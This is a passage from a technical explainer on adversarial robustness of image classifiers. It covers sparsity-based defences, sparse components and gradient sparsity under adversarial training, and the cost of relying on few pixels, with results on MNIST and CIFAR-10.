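If a pixel has a mean shift of 0.05 and the budget is 0.2, its weight stays near zero during training but is rarely exactly zero. When the weight is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the average step increases the weight in proportion to 0.05. Once the weight is slightly positive, the average step decreases it in proportion to 0.15 (0.2 − 0.05). Counting exact zeros after training would therefore miss most of the effect.

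### Filtering the image before a linear classifier

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a different defence, which leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and removes most of the attack from the image. The defence rewrites each image as a sum of fixed patterns called wavelets, keeps only the K patterns with the largest coefficients, and passes the simplified image to a linear classifier.

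Suppose the image has N pixels and the classifier's average absolute weight is m. Without the filter, the attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = εNm. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter makes the same perturbation, but only the part along the K kept patterns gets through. Each kept pattern contributes εm on average, so the attack now lowers the margin by about εKm, which is K/N of its original effect.

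The result rests on several assumptions:

- K patterns are enough to reproduce the unattacked image exactly.
- The weights are independent random draws from one distribution, with mean and median zero.
- The attack is too weak to change which patterns the filter keeps. This holds if the smallest kept coefficient is more than 2εM, where M is the largest ℓ1 norm of any pattern.

Trained weights are not independent draws, so K/N describes a typical classifier in an imagined collection and not any particular one.

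An attacker who knows about the filter can aim at the kept patterns. Marzi and colleagues prove that if the patterns are localized and the weights bounded, the effect of this attack is at most of order K times a power of log N. The effect also depends on the size of the patterns. If the weights are Gaussian and each kept pattern covers 16 pixels evenly without overlapping the others, the informed attacker has about √16 = 4 times the effect of the uninformed one.

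They tested the filter on MNIST 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, which they retrained on the filtered images. Keeping 2% of the coefficients, or about 16, worked best.

| Attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker ignores the filter | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attacker accounts for the filter | 0% | 94.62% |

Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this budget is half as large, relative to the brightness range, as the one Goodfellow and colleagues used. The 94.62% is not a guaranteed minimum, because the informed attack assumes that the filter's choice of patterns stays fixed, and an attacker who changes that choice might do more damage. When Marzi and colleagues kept more coefficients, their informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, so it was not the strongest attack possible. They say that stronger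 iterative attacks would be easy to devise for that case.

The experiment supports using few features per image, but it doesn't show that a robust linear classifier has few nonzero weights. The filter can keep different patterns for a 3 and a 7, or for two different 3s. The combined classifier is therefore nonlinear, and its weights can be spread over the whole image even though each decision depends on about 16 coefficients.

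In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) applied the same filter to every image. Principal component analysis summarizes an image by a few weighted sums of its pixels, called components, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. A sparse version sets most of the pixel weights in each component to zero. They compared the two versions on MNIST and on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and frogs. They reduced each image to 100 to 200 components and fed these into a small neural network. On MNIST, each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels.

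The two versions had almost the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Under a one-step ℓ∞ attack on MNIST with ε = 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At ε = 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. The sparse version also did better on the photographs and under iterative attacks. Its advantage was generally smaller under Euclidean attacks, and slight under an attack that could only query the model's outputs.

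Steunou and colleagues explain this with the ℓ1 norm. If W contains the pixel weights of the components and a linear classifier assigns weights u to the components, the whole classifier has pixel weights Wᵀu, and the attack lowers the margin by ε‖Wᵀu‖₁. They argue that zeros in W make this norm smaller.

Sparse components don't necessarily make the classifier more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Every component must have Euclidean length 1, so a component with fewer nonzero weights has larger ones. A component with equal weights on 39 of the 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of √39, or about 6, compared with 28 if it uses every pixel, so an ℓ∞ attack has much less effect on it. But 100 such components together have 3,900 nonzero weights, about five for each pixel. If the classifier adds up all 100 components with random signs, the ℓ1 norm of the combined pixel weights, ‖Wᵀu‖₁, is about 235 with sparse components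 and 223 with dense ones.

Sparse components reduce the effect of the attack only if they share pixels or the classifier relies on few of them. The networks in the experiments are nonlinear and have no single vector u, so we can't tell from the measured accuracies whether a smaller ‖Wᵀu‖₁ causes the advantage.

### Sparser gradients in neural networks

In a neural network, the closest equivalent to a linear classifier's weight on a pixel is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. Saliency maps display this gradient. Chalasani and colleagues used a related measure, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the actual one and multiplies the average for each pixel by the change in that pixel.

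They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and logistic regressions on two tabular datasets, one about mushrooms and one about emails. In every case, they found an ε at which adversarial training made the attributions sparser with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy.

For logistic regression, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights made attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training did. For the convolutional networks, it made them much less sparse than adversarial training did at the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that sparse attributions in a deep network don't necessarily come from sparse weights.

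In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk and colleagues (2026) prove a result for networks with one hidden layer. Their training objective has three parts:

1. the ordinary loss;
2. the average amount by which the worst allowed perturbation moves the output against the label;
3. weight decay, which is λ times half the sum of the squared weights.

They let the number of examples n and the number of hidden neurons grow while ε and λ shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio. One permitted choice is n neurons and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives a budget of 0.046 for 10,000 examples. A subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a function that minimizes the expected loss and, among all functions that do so, has the smallest value of

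average ‖gradient‖₁ + α × complexity.

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity is the smallest weight decay penalty of any such network that represents the function. For a linear classifier, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂.

Because ε goes to zero, the theorem only identifies which function training selects when several are equally good without an attack. With the cross-entropy loss that most networks use, its assumptions leave only one function with the lowest expected loss, so the penalty doesn't affect which function training selects. The soft-thresholding rule behaves the same way, since its weights return to the standard ones as ε goes to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a fixed attack budget removes useful pixels.

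In a two-dimensional experiment by Lunk and colleagues, both labels are equally likely in the central square of the data, so the data don't determine where the boundary should run there. The theorem is about this kind of freedom. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced boundaries in the square that ran partly parallel to the axes, so the output depended mainly on one feature at a time. Training against Euclidean attacks produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

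For images, Lunk and colleagues used Hoyer sparsity, which is

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√d − 1)

for a gradient g with d entries. It is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Since ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is √N_eff, we can convert their values to effective numbers of features. The next table does this for networks with one hidden layer that distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, counting each of the 3,072 color values as a feature. The conversion is approximate because the values describe many images at once.

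| Training | Hoyer sparsity | Approximate N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with or without weight decay | 0.12 | 2,400 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| Objective from the theorem | 0.22 | 1,900 |

The change is in the predicted direction, but these gradients are far from sparse in the ordinary sense. A vector pointing in a random direction would have an N_eff of about 1,960. The adversarially trained network's gradient is about as uneven as a random vector, and the standard network's is more even.

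They also found that larger training budgets gave higher Hoyer sparsity in deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, even a small budget, which left ordinary accuracy about the same, lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. That share is harder to interpret because shrinking the whole gradient also raises it. In the ImageNet network they examined, very few gradient entries were exactly zero.

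Their control experiments give better evidence about the cause. Without an attack, changing the strength of weight decay barely affected Hoyer sparsity. Training against Euclidean attacks changed accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell slightly as the budget grew. The linear theory predicts this difference from ℓ∞ training. A Euclidean attack leaves the relative weights unchanged when the features are equally noisy, and can spread them when the noise is unequal.

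### From gradients back to weights

One gradient is enough to calculate a linear classifier's N_eff, but a network's gradient can change from image to image. For example, a network could recognize 98 kinds of digit images and use a separate set of eight pixels for each kind. Each gradient would have an N_eff of at most 8, but the network would use all 784 pixels. A linear classifier can't change which pixels it uses from image to image, so sparse gradients in a network don't show that a robust linear classifier for the same images would ignore most pixels.

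These measurements also don't show which pixels the network still uses, because gradient sparsity measures only how uneven the gradient is. Tsipras and colleagues compared weights with mean shifts, but a pixel in a photograph may have nearly the same average brightness in both classes and still matter as part of an edge or a shape. The threshold on mean shifts therefore has no simple equivalent for photographs.

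For a linear score, integrated gradients give each pixel an attribution equal to its weight multiplied by its difference from the reference image. If the reference is black, every black pixel gets zero attribution whatever its weight, so a digit on a black background has sparse attributions even when all the weights are equal. The sparsity of a single attribution map is therefore weak evidence about the weights, though comparing two classifiers on the same images reduces this problem.

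The gradient measurements support the narrower claim that ℓ∞ training makes a network's local response less even. The Euclidean controls suggest that the shape of the attack is responsible.

### The cost of relying on few pixels

A classifier that depends on fewer pixels may be easier to fool by covering those pixels. Duan, Chen and colleagues report in *Inequality phenomenon in ℓ∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (2023) that a few features dominate the predictions of ℓ∞-trained networks. They also found that simple attacks, which added noise to the important features or covered them, easily fooled the networks.

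This effect can be large in a linear classifier. On the data with one shift of 1 and a hundred shifts of 0.2, the best robust weights at ε = 0.2 use only the large-shift feature, so deleting that feature reduces the robust classifier to guessing. The same deletion raises the standard classifier's error only from 1.3% to 2.3%, because it still has the other hundred features.

*Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in $\ell_{\infty}$-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) proposes a way to reduce this weakness. During ℓ∞ training, the method also rewards input gradients that point in the same direction as those of a fixed, ordinarily trained network. In the paper's experiments, the attributions became much more even, and the networks became more robust to noise and covered pixels while staying robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

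For a linear classifier, the same method would pull w towards the standard weights. In the example, this would reduce ℓ∞ robustness only slightly at ε = 0.1, where those weights are nearly optimal. At ε = 0.2, making the classifier withstand the loss of its strongest feature would greatly reduce its ℓ∞ robustness.
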